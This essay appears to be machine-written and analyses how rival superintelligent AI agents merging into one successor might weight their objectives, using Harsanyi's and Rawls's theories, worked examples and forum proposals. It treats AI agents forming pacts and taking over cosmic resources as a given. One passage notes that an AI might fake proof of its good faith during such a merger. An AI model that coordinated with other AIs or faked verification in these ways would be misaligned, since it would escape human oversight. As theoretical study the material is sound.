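# Harsanyi and Rawls on how to weight the objectives of merging AI agents

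## Merging two agents' objectives and what the weights decide

A value handshake is a proposed deal in which rival superintelligent AI agents stop competing, build one successor that pursues a mix of their objectives, and hand their resources over to it. The deal has to set how much each objective counts in the mix. Economists and philosophers worked on a similar question when they asked how a society should weigh the conflicting interests of its members. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both approached it by imagining people who choose the rules without knowing whose place in society they will occupy. Harsanyi concluded that such people would add up everyone's utility with equal weight, while Rawls concluded that they would give priority to whoever ends up worst off. For two merging agents, these answers can produce quite different successors.

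### Paperclips and thumbtacks

The best-known version of the story comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in his half-serious April Fools' Day essay *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI whose goal is to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet and consider fighting. Either might lose everything, and both would have to put resources into weapons instead of their goals. Even the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might take revenge on a scale that ruins the universe for everybody. If both can predict who would win, there is also little point in fighting. Suppose they agree that the paperclip maker would win with probability 60% and the thumbtack maker with probability 40%. Alexander suggests that both rewrite themselves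 into an agreed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix".

Alexander argues that the agents may do better to merge than to split the universe in half, because some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks. A single successor can put each resource to its best use without any trading, and it can also present a united front to outsiders.

The programmer Wei Dai (2008) had already made the economic case for merging in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on superintelligence, by comparing two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss good deals because each side knows things that the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the continuing expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' aims. Dai thought that AIs could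 avoid most agency costs because they would need to check only once, while building the successor, that it will optimise the agreed objective. He expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He even suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. His argument depends heavily on that check being reliable, and sceptics in later forum discussions pointed out that an AI clever enough to prove its good faith may also be clever enough to fake the proof.

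The terms matter even when the check works. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers several parties who might jointly own one machine, and observes that if the terms do not attract all of them, they may build separate, competing machines instead. There would then be no shared machine, so the question of whose values it ought to serve would not arise.

### What a utility number means

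The proposed "60-40 mix" is a successor that maximises a weighted sum of two utility functions, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. It may do something very different from turning 60% of the universe into paperclips, for reasons that depend on what the utility numbers mean.

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over gambles. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. Early in the twentieth century, economists doubted that such numbers meant anything. According to the course text *Preference*, ordinalists like Vilfredo Pareto held that only choices give secure evidence about utility. If someone picks tea over coffee, tea has the greater utility for them, but we can't tell from the choice how much greater.

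An agent's choices between gambles supply the missing information. If an agent likes tea best, water least, and coffee somewhere between, we can offer it a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability *p* and water otherwise, and adjust *p* until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, coffee lies seven tenths of the way from water to tea on the agent's scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for any agent whose preferences obey four axioms. Roughly, the agent can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle, it treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change its ranking of them. The blog post *A fungibility theorem* calls any agent that obeys the axioms an optimiser, meaning that it always maximises the expected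 value of some function of outcomes.

The procedure leaves the zero point and the unit of utility open. Water could have utility 0 and tea 1, or water 32 and tea 212, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. This is harmless for a single agent, which makes the same choices on either scale.

For a merger, the unit is not harmless at all. Write *u*_P and *u*_T for the utilities of the paperclip agent P and the thumbtack agent T. The successor maximises

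*w* × *u*_P + (1 − *w*) × *u*_T,

where *w* is the merger weight on P and 1 − *w* the weight on T. Adding 5 to all of T's numbers raises every option by the same amount and changes nothing. Multiplying all of T's numbers by 10 leaves T's own preferences exactly as they were, yet it makes T count ten times as much in the sum. So "60-40" has no meaning until the parties fix a common unit, and how they should do that is a hard problem in its own right. The calculations below use one convention, which sets each agent's worst attainable outcome to 0 and its best to 1.

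Before any question of weights, it is unclear whether AI systems would have anything as tidy as a utility function. A system's preferences might be tangled up in a neural network in a form that nobody can extract and average. Dai replied that the AIs might only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode the function, and that AIs able to do so would outcompete those that could not. The handshake story depends on this conjecture or something like it.

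### Two regions

Suppose agents P and T have two regions to divide. Devoting all of region 1 to P's objective achieves 0.9 of P's maximum, while devoting it all to T's objective achieves 0.8 of T's maximum. For region 2, the corresponding values are 0.1 for P and 0.2 for T. The agents can split either region, and each part yields value in proportion to its size.

Each outcome is a pair of utilities, with P's first. Using everything for paperclips gives (1, 0), and using everything for thumbtacks gives (0, 1). Giving region 1 to P and region 2 to T yields (0.9, 0.2). The reverse assignment yields (0.1, 0.8), which is a poor use of both regions.

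The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable outcomes at which neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Here it consists of two straight edges, one from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2) and one from (0.9, 0.2) to (0, 1). Halving each region, as in the peace treaty that Alexander rejects, produces (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the frontier. If T instead takes all of region 2 and 7/17 of region 1, each agent gets 9/17, about 0.53. The gain is small because the two agents value the regions in similar proportions, and it would be larger if their valuations differed more.

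A successor that takes over both regions with weight *w* on P can treat each region separately. Region 1 adds 0.9*w* to the sum if it goes to paperclips and 0.8(1 − *w*) if it goes to thumbtacks. The successor therefore chooses paperclips there when 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 8/17, or about 0.47. In region 2, it chooses paperclips when 0.1*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 2/3.

| Weight on P | What the successor does | P's utility | T's utility |
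| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 8/17 | thumbtacks everywhere | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 8/17 | thumbtacks in region 2, any division of region 1 | anything from 0 to 0.9 | from 1 down to 0.2 |
| between 8/17 and 2/3 | paperclips in region 1, thumbtacks in region 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| exactly 2/3 | paperclips in region 1, any division of region 2 | anything from 0.9 to 1 | from 0.2 down to 0 |
| above 2/3 | paperclips everywhere | 1 | 0 |

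Weights of 60-40 therefore give P nine tenths of its maximum and T one fifth, and so do weights of 50-50. But if T had 60-40 odds of winning a war, and the weights matched those odds, P would get nothing. The weights set how much of one agent's utility the successor will give up for a unit of the other's, and what each agent gets depends on which outcomes are available.

The same weights can produce a different division if the agents value the regions differently. Suppose region 1 is worth 0.8 to P and 0.9 to T, and region 2 is worth 0.2 to P and 0.1 to T. Weights of 60-40 now give P both regions. The weights also don't preserve what each side could expect from fighting. In the original example, a costless war that T wins with probability 0.4 is worth 0.4 to T, twice what T gets from the 60-40 successor, though T might not actually fight over the difference.

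Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gives a starker case. A paperclip AI and a staple AI each get utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its own item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or taking half the universe each. A merged AI that maximises the unweighted sum of the two utilities will pursue only the goal with the better chance, even if the chances are 51% and 49%. The AI whose goal has the worse chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both could accept something like an even chance for each goal, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a gamble between two outcomes to the better of the two. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

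Weights are the best way to keep decisions made in different places consistent. Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations in distant parts of a multiverse, argues that the full gains from trade require everyone to maximise the same impartially weighted sum. The two regions show why the sum has to be the same. If one manager runs region 1 with a weight of 0.45 on P and another runs region 2 with a weight of 0.7, the first makes thumbtacks and the second makes paperclips, and the outcome is (0.1, 0.8). Giving region 2 to T and a sixth of region 1 to P would have yielded about (0.15, 0.87), which is better for both agents.

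### Flat edges and a lottery

The outcome (9/17, 9/17), which treats the two agents alike, lies in the middle of the long edge, and no weight makes the successor prefer it to every other outcome. At *w* = 8/17 the successor is indifferent among all the points on that edge, including the one where P gets nothing, and at any other weight it prefers a corner. The same happens on any flat part of a frontier. Every frontier outcome maximises some weighted sum, because the attainable outcomes form a convex set (the agents can always mix two options) and a straight line can touch such a set at any point of its boundary. But where the boundary is straight, the line that touches one point inside an edge touches the whole edge.

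One could add a tie-breaking rule that requires the successor to divide region 1 in the right proportion, but it would be fragile. If region 1 turned out to be worth 0.89 to P instead of the 0.9 everyone had expected, there would be no tie, and a successor with weight 8/17 would make thumbtacks everywhere.

cousin_it, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed a sturdier remedy, in which the two AIs bargain over a probability distribution on weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build the successor with those. In the example, they could draw equal weights, which lead to (0.9, 0.2), with probability 10/17, and weights of 40-60, which lead to (0, 1), with probability 7/17. Before the draw, each agent then expects exactly 9/17. The same method works for Dai's paperclips and staples, where the agents toss a fair coin and then build a successor that maximises only the winner's item.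 The successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser because the randomness happened before it existed.

This works, but after the draw P has either 0.9 or nothing, and an agent that loses the lottery will want to back out unless the agreement binds it. The proposal also doesn't specify which distribution the agents should pick. The same commenter split every conflict into enforcement, which he thought AIs could manage fairly easily, and bargaining over which frontier outcome to aim for. He reported that people on the forum had tried many times to find a fair bargaining method and had failed.

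### Choosing without knowing who one is

If the weights follow each party's odds of winning a war, the stronger party gets more because it is stronger. Many people would hesitate to call that fair, and Rawls's theory responds to this concern. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had asked what contract people would make in a state of nature, before any government existed. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026), Rawls objected that this starting point lets the advantages of the strong and the cunning shape the contract. He proposed that people instead choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the affected parties they will be.

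The veil can hide more or less information. In the *Lexicon*'s example, a litigant must choose a rule about who pays the lawyers without knowing whether she will be plaintiff or defendant; a thicker veil would also hide whether she is rich or poor. For P and T, a thin veil might let each agent know about the two regions and the odds of war, and hide only which agent it is. A thicker one could also hide the odds. Rawls's veil is very thick and hides even people's aims in life.

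Rawls made the phrase "veil of ignorance" famous with *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, but the economist William Vickrey had used the idea in 1945 and Harsanyi in 1953, both to argue for adding up utilities.

Alexander suggests something similar for AIs. He writes that a pact of superintelligences could give its weaker members less weight, but might choose to give them more than their strength would earn, since each member would then do better if it turned out to be weak. He concludes that if they negotiate this way, the pact will maximise the total utility of every entity willing to join, counting each member's utility equally. We can test that conclusion in the two-region example by asking which merger weights, or which lottery over them, P and T would choose if neither knew whether it was the paperclip maker or the thumbtack maker.

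## Harsanyi's impartial observer and the equal chance of being either agent

Harsanyi's answer is to imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being P or T and picks the outcome it would prefer given those odds. He first presented the idea in two pages, without formulas, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He returned to it almost as briefly in 1955 and formalized it only in a 1977 book. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe him as departing from the prevailing approach. Welfare economists of the time ranked alternatives as if everyone knew exactly what each would bring, while Harsanyi started from the theory of choice between gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently developed.

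### Taking on the other agent's aims

The observer ranks pairs of an outcome and an identity. For example, "thumbtacks everywhere, as P" and "thumbtacks everywhere, as T" are different pairs, and the observer would much rather be T than P in that universe.

For this to work, the observer must be unsure of their preferences as well as their position. Vickrey (1945) imagined someone choosing an economy to join, with an equal chance of taking each member's position while keeping their own tastes. That does little harm when the only question is who gets how much money, since everybody wants more of it. It doesn't work for P and T, because a paperclip maker that keeps its preference for paperclips will choose paperclips everywhere, even if it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Harsanyi closed this gap in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons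 of Utility* (1955), where he required the observer to have an equal chance of taking on each person's attitudes and tastes as well as their circumstances. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thinks the moral interest of the argument depends on this step. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), he objects that someone who judges everything by their own preferences has not left their own point of view, even if they don't know where in society they will end up.

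Under Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, when the observer imagines being P, it must rank outcomes and gambles exactly as P does. It can't decide that P would be better off caring about something other than paperclips. Harsanyi defended this by arguing that each individual's own preferences are the basic standard for judging how well off that individual is.

The principle settles only comparisons within one identity, so it does not determine whether it is worse to be P in a universe of thumbtacks or T in a universe of paperclips. Amartya Sen's human example of such a hard comparison is whether it is worse to eat beef as a devout Hindu or pork as a devout Muslim. Harsanyi needs the observer to be able to answer every question of this kind, and to say how much worse one position is than the other.

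### The proof for two agents

Write V(*x*, P) for the observer's utility of outcome *x* when it is P. The observer obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it ranks gambles over pairs by their expected utility. Choosing outcome *x* gives it an even chance of being P in *x* or T in *x*, which is worth

½V(*x*, P) + ½V(*x*, T).

By the principle of acceptance, V(*x*, P) must rank every gamble as P's own utility *u*_P does. The two scales can then differ only in their zero point and unit, so

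V(*x*, P) = *c*_P + *s*_P × *u*_P(*x*).

With P's own utility running from 0 to 1, *c*_P is the point on the observer's scale where P's worst outcome falls, and *s*_P is the distance from there up to P's best outcome. Call that distance P's span. The same reasoning applies to T, and substituting both gives

½(*c*_P + *c*_T) + ½*s*_P × *u*_P(*x*) + ½*s*_T × *u*_T(*x*).

The first term is the same whatever outcome the observer chooses, so it can be ignored. The other terms form a weighted sum in which P's share of the weight is *s*_P / (*s*_P + *s*_T). If the spans are equal, the merger weights are 50-50 and the observer maximises the average of the two utilities.

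Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, go through the same steps with two people dividing fruit. They add that the unit of anyone's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can always choose scales with the spans built in, which makes the formula a plain sum. This is why Harsanyi's result usually appears as an unweighted average. But the average is unweighted only on scales fixed by the observer's own comparisons. Setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, as the two-region example does, assumes that the spans are equal, meaning that the difference between total failure and total success matters as much when one is P as when one is T. Whether anything justifies that assumption for very unlike agents is a separate problem.

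### What the observer picks

Given equal spans, the observer's value for each outcome in the two-region example is the average of the two utilities.

| Outcome | P's utility | T's utility | Value to the observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| region 1 to P, region 2 to T | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| the equal outcome | 9/17 | 9/17 | about 0.53 |
| everything to P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| everything to T | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
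| each region halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| region 1 to T, region 2 to P | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The observer accepts a deal that leaves T with a fifth of its maximum. It also rejects the lottery over weights that would give each agent an expected 9/17, because the observer's own expected value would also be 9/17, less than it gets by choosing equal weights outright.

Harsanyi can answer the objection that this choice is reckless for someone with an even chance of being T, because the utilities already include each agent's attitude to risk. T's utility of 0.2 means that T is indifferent between this outcome and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of thumbtacks everywhere and no thumbtacks otherwise. The observer can therefore convert any outcome into an equivalent chance of complete success for whichever agent it turns out to be. The unequal deal is equivalent to a 55% chance and the equal one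 to about 53%. An observer who chose the equal outcome to be safe would give up about two percentage points of that chance for a caution that, by assumption, neither agent's preferences call for.

Harsanyi thought ordinary moral judgement supported him in such cases. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. He says the healthy patient should get the drug because it would do "much more good" there, and an observer with an even chance of being either patient would presumably agree. T is roughly in the cancer patient's position, since region 1 does more for P than it would for T. But the comparison is of limited help, because the doctor chooses between a recovery and a few months,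 while region 1 is worth 0.9 to P and 0.8 to T. Few people have a firm intuition about a gap that small.

If the two agents swapped valuations, the observer would choose (0.2, 0.9), giving P the 0.2, so the result doesn't favour P as such. It doesn't depend on the agents' strength either, because the observer doesn't consider the odds of war.

The observer's choice does depend on the spans. Suppose the observer thinks the difference between failure and success matters *k* times as much when one is T as when one is P. The unequal deal is then worth 0.9 + 0.2*k*, compared with *k* for thumbtacks everywhere and 1 for paperclips everywhere. The observer prefers the unequal deal only if *k* is between 1/2 and 9/8, so an observer who thinks T's success matters 13% more than P's will choose thumbtacks everywhere.

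### Why the chance is even

A natural objection is that P was never going to be T. Nobody assigned the two agents' identities at random before they met, and P knows which agent it is.

Harsanyi separated what people prefer out of self-interest from what they prefer on impersonal grounds, and he wanted an account of the impersonal kind. In the 1953 paper, as Mongin quotes it, an impersonal judgement is one that a person would make in complete ignorance of their own position, which "would be the case" if they had exactly the same chance of occupying every position. Both the ignorance and the equal chance are hypothetical. By the late 1970s Harsanyi was calling this the equiprobability model of value judgements, a name that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say he preferred. For example, a landlord who says that rent control is unjust is making a moral judgement on Harsanyi's account, and not just reporting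 his own interests, if he would say the same with an equal chance of being any landlord or tenant in the city.

On this reading, the observer uses an even chance because only an even chance favours neither agent. Evidence about who is likely to be whom has no bearing on it. Setting the chance of being P at 60%, based on the odds of war, would bring back the advantage of strength that Harsanyi's model is meant to exclude.

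Harsanyi thought little was left to dispute once the observer has an equal chance of being either agent. The observer then faces a choice under uncertainty, and he held that a rational person facing such a choice maximises expected utility. In 1975 he called this view the dominant school of thought. He and Rawls disagreed over the decision rule.

Harsanyi described the moral point of view as that of "a sympathetic but impartial observer", a phrase that draws on Adam Smith. Many of his readers attribute the observer's sympathy to the acceptance assumption and its impartiality to the equal chance of being either agent.

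### What the theorem proves

Mongin argues that this matching has a problem. If the equal chance is a moral rule that everyone must count equally, then the argument assumes the equal weights it is meant to derive. Deriving the additive form also shows little, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms go a long way towards guaranteeing it. If the equal chance instead describes an observer who knows nothing about its identity, then it needs its own defence. Treating complete ignorance as equal probability is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, to which there are well-known objections. Rawls took these as one reason to exclude probabilities altogether. Mongin keeps the probabilities but drops the requirement that they be equal.

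In his version, the observer has some degree of belief that it is P, and its choices reveal what that is. The method compares two sets of preferences. One covers gambles with stated odds, such as a 30% chance of being P with everything and a 70% chance of being T with nothing, and these preferences fix the spans. The other covers outcomes where the observer's identity is simply unknown. Suppose the stated-odds choices show equal spans, and the observer is indifferent, when its identity is unknown, between (0.9, 0.2) and (0, 1). If *p* is its probability of being P, then

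0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*,

which gives *p* = 8/17. This observer acts as though it were slightly more likely to be T. Mongin proves that, under his axioms, the probabilities are unique and serve as the weights. This also removes an embarrassment of the older versions, in which anyone could rescale one individual's utilities and so change the weights without breaking an axiom. But the weights need not be equal, and two observers with different beliefs will have different weights.

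He also sketches an observer that relies on objective frequencies. If nine tenths of the AIs that civilisations build were paperclip makers and the rest thumbtack makers, such an observer would presumably put a weight of 0.9 on P, even though the merger involves one agent of each kind. In the two-region example, the merged agent would then make paperclips in both regions.

Mongin's other main objection concerns the comparisons between identities. For observers to arrive at the same average, they must all rank the pairs in the same way. Harsanyi argued that they would, because preferences have causes, and so every observer with complete knowledge of psychology would calculate the same level of satisfaction for a person with given tastes in a given situation. Mongin grants this far-fetched psychology but argues that observers can predict a preference without sharing it. Two people may agree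 exactly on how satisfied a rich banker and a poor shoemaker are, and one may still prefer to be the banker, with a banker's worries, while the other prefers to be the shoemaker.

Without that agreement, the theorem gives a separate average for each observer, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. This could considerably damage a merger. An observer who takes the two spans to be equal will choose (0.9, 0.2), and one who thinks T's span is 1.2 times P's will choose thumbtacks everywhere, though both are impartial in Harsanyi's sense and neither has made a mistake.

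In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik suggested that society could combine the observers' rankings using Harsanyi's other result, the aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum from respect for unanimous preferences. Mongin doubts that unanimity should settle disputes between moral views so directly, and notes that the theorem fails when the observers hold different probabilities. The remaining option is to compare amounts of well-being, which might be objective, instead of preferences. That could yield a single formula for everyone, but its weights would generally be unequal, and it would rest on philosophical argument, not a theorem.

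He concludes that the theorem cannot "bridge the whole gap from impartiality to utilitarianism". This seems right, but it matters less for P and T than for moral philosophy, because two agents negotiating a merger, or the people who design them, can stipulate that each counts equally. They would then be assuming the equal weights, and they would still have to agree on the spans. They can still use Harsanyi's result that an observer who maximises expected utility, with any fixed probabilities and any fixed spans, will end up with a weighted sum.

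### When the outcomes are uncertain too

Harsanyi's observer doesn't know who it is, but it knows the odds of everything else. Real agents might have no reliable odds for how many paperclips region 1 would yield. *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty* (Berens and Chochua) extends the theorem to such cases by having the observer take on each individual's beliefs along with their preferences. When the observer imagines being P, it uses P's forecast. It doesn't form its own forecast or average those of P and T.

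The observer then maximises a sum with one term for each individual. Each term is the chance of being that individual multiplied by an increasing, possibly nonlinear, function of their utility. The utility reflects the individual's own beliefs about the odds, including how unsure they are of those odds and how much they mind being unsure.

Berens and Chochua illustrate the effect of beliefs with a case from Afghanistan in 2005, when American soldiers on a secret mission had to decide whether to kill or release goatherds who had come across them. In the model, three soldiers rank the possible results the same way but differ in how sure they are of the chance that the goatherds will talk. The observer assigns a value of 0.8751 to releasing the goatherds and 0.8714 to killing them. Treating the soldiers' doubts as ordinary odds lowers the value of release to 0.8657, which reverses the ranking.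 The differences are tiny, and Berens and Chochua chose the parameters to show that a reversal can happen, so the example is not evidence of how often one would.

The curvature of the transformation, an idea they take from earlier work by Simon Grant and colleagues, matters even when everyone knows the odds. It depends on whether the observer cares where chance enters. Chance can determine who one turns out to be, which they call accidents of birth, or what then happens to that individual, which they call life chances. If the observer is indifferent between the two, the transformation is a straight line and, when the odds are known, the formula is a weighted sum of Harsanyi's kind. If the observer prefers life chances, the transformation flattens as utility rises, so gains to an agent with low utility count for more.

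If the observer takes the square root of each agent's utility and has an even chance of being either agent, the deal (0.9, 0.2) is worth about 0.70 and the equal outcome about 0.73, so the observer now prefers the equal outcome. Its best outcome is roughly (0.60, 0.47), partway along the long edge of the frontier. The agents could reach that outcome on average through a lottery with about a two-in-three chance of equal weights and a one-in-three chance of 40-60 weights.

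## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and why it leaves the weights open

P and T can arrive at a weighted sum without imagining being each other. In the same 1955 article where he gave the observer an equal chance of taking on each person's tastes, Harsanyi also proved the aggregation theorem. It involves no veil of ignorance, so both agents can know exactly who they are. The theorem concerns a group that ranks gambles and respects whatever preferences its members share.

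The theorem has three conditions: each party obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group (here, the successor) obeys them too, and the group respects ex-ante Pareto. Ex-ante Pareto means that the group must rank one gamble above another if, before the outcomes are known, at least one party prefers it and none prefers the other. If everyone also uses the same odds, a group that meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For P and T, that sum is again *w* × *u*_P + (1 − *w*) × *u*_T. The theorem extends badly to parties with different beliefs, which Mongin and Pivato treat as a challenge to any use of it.

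The theorem's constraints on the weights depend on how strong the Pareto condition is. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato lists the versions, each adding to the one before.

| What the group must respect | What follows for the weights |
| --- | --- |
| If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group | They can be positive, zero or negative |
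| If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group | They are zero or positive |
| If, in addition, at least one party prefers that gamble, so does the group | They are all positive |

A successor that maximises *u*_P − *u*_T meets the first requirement, even though it works to prevent thumbtacks. A successor that ignores T entirely meets both the first and the second. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the first, and he suggested the third in a footnote.

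The weights are unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same number, if for each party there is a pair of gambles between which only that party has a preference. P and T meet this condition. P prefers the outcome (0.9, 0.2) to a gamble with an 80% chance of paperclips everywhere and a 20% chance of thumbtacks everywhere, while T is indifferent. If the chances are 90% and 10%, T prefers the outcome and P is indifferent.

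The weights may not be unique when there are three parties. Suppose a third agent, M, has a utility function equal to the sum of P's and T's. A successor that maximises *u*_P + *u*_T + *u*_M then behaves exactly like one that maximises 3*u*_P + 3*u*_T − *u*_M, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether M's weight is 1 or −1.

### The proof with fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people and a few pieces of fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, but both like bananas best and coconuts least. We want to know how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. Since the group obeys the axioms, this outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives both people bananas with some probability *x* and both coconuts otherwise, so its score is *x*.

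The first step compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss 1 | apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | coconuts for both |
| Toss 2 | apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By ex-ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good.

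The next step is to value the results of toss 2. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.7, with a coconut at 0 and a banana at 1. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so the group must treat her apple as a 0.7 chance of a banana. If the group rates "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" at 0.6, then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Similarly, if Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5 and the group rates "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob" at 0.4, the other result, "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob", is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

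Now put the two steps together. Toss 1 is worth ½*x*, because coconuts for both score 0. Toss 2 is worth ½ × 0.42 + ½ × 0.20. The tosses are equally good, so

*x* = 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62,

which is 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's. The same steps work for any other fruit.

The first step is the most open to doubt. In toss 1, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in toss 2 exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer toss 1, but ex-ante Pareto rules out that preference because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two tosses. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and reject it for gambles.

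The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but didn't state it until 1992, nine years after the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out. P and T don't satisfy it, since no universe is both all paperclips and all thumbtacks. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they use harder algebra and don't guarantee unique weights.

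### Where equal weights would have to come from

The premises do not determine the weights 0.6 and 0.4. These weights reflect how good the group thinks it is for one person to have the best fruit while the other has the worst, and any two positive weights that add up to 1 would also satisfy the premises. In the two-region example, a successor with a weight of 0.99 on P makes paperclips everywhere, and one with a weight of 0.01 on P makes thumbtacks everywhere. Both meet every condition of the theorem.

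People often describe the theorem as if it gave equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, presents it as a compelling argument for total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, though its appendix notes that the original theorem lets some people's votes count for more than others'. The confusion comes partly from notation. As with the observer's formula, we can build the weights into the scales, so the sum looks unweighted even though Ann still counts one and a half times as much as Bob. Harsanyi got equal weights from a separate argument, in which the observer has an equal chance of being anyone.

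Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points out that the original theorem has no way to express the requirement that the group treat its members alike, which social choice theorists call anonymity. Anonymity means that the group's ranking would stay the same if P and T exchanged utility functions. It therefore requires a rule that covers other possible preferences as well as the actual ones, whereas the theorem takes one fixed set of preferences as given.

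Mongin proves a version of the theorem for such rules. He assumes that the group's ranking of two options depends only on the parties' utilities for those two options. The weights then don't depend on the parties' preferences, but they can still be unequal, as in a rule that always counts the first party double. Adding an anonymity condition makes the weights equal.

Anonymity gives a sensible result only if the utilities are on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk supply one with a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose total success is the same level for P and T, and total failure is too. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in who succeeds, so the successor must be indifferent between them. That requires *w* = 1 − *w*, so the weights are 50-50. The assumption about levels plays the same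 role here as the observer's equal spans, and the theorem does not support it.

Harsanyi thought the group did not need a prior comparison of utilities. A rational person who bets must act as if they had assigned probabilities, even with little evidence, and he argued that a rational group must likewise act as if it had compared its members' utilities. Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons, implies them or does neither. A successor with 50-50 weights acts as if P's success matters as much as T's, even if nobody has judged that it does.

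### What a successor loses without a sum

Suppose P and T face a choice that they can't divide as neatly as the two regions. The successor can choose all paperclips, with utilities (1, 0), all thumbtacks, with utilities (0, 1), or a compromise, with utilities (0.4, 0.4). It can also toss a fair coin to choose between the first two, which gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the toss to the compromise.

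A successor can protect the worse-off agent by scoring each final outcome by the lower of the two utilities and maximising the expected score. Both results of the toss score 0 and the compromise scores 0.4, so the successor chooses the compromise even though both agents prefer the toss. It obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violates ex-ante Pareto.

Another way is to work out each agent's expected utility first and then maximise the lower of the two. The toss now scores 0.5 and the compromise 0.4, so the successor tosses the coin. If it lands in P's favour, making only paperclips would give T nothing and score 0, while another toss would score 0.5. So the successor tosses again, and it will do the same after every toss and never make a paperclip. If someone takes the coin away, it chooses the compromise that it rejected at the start. This successor respects the agents' shared preference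 for the toss, but it breaks the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either.

A weighted sum avoids both problems. Whatever the weights, either (1, 0) or (0, 1) scores at least 0.5, so the successor never chooses the compromise. It also never wants to repeat a toss. But unless the weights are equal, it skips the toss and gives everything to the agent with the larger weight, so T would be foolish to join a 60-40 merger that faced this choice.

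The first design would do no harm in the two-region example, because the agents can split the regions, and 9/17 each is better for both than the toss. It causes trouble when goods can't be divided or when outcomes are uncertain for reasons nobody controls. For example, a project might yield either (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9), with equal chances. Both agents expect 0.6 from it and would choose it over a certain 0.5 each, but the first design rules it out because the lower utility will be 0.3 either way. Over a thousand small, independent projects of this kind, the gains and losses would mostly even out, and the first design would no longer rule them out. The conflict with unanimity is therefore most serious for large gambles that happen once.

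Mongin thinks the theorem is most defensible as a source of impossibility results. Anyone who accepts its premises, along with his condition about pairs of options, cannot "turn Rawlsian" about income distribution.

### An AI that acts for everybody

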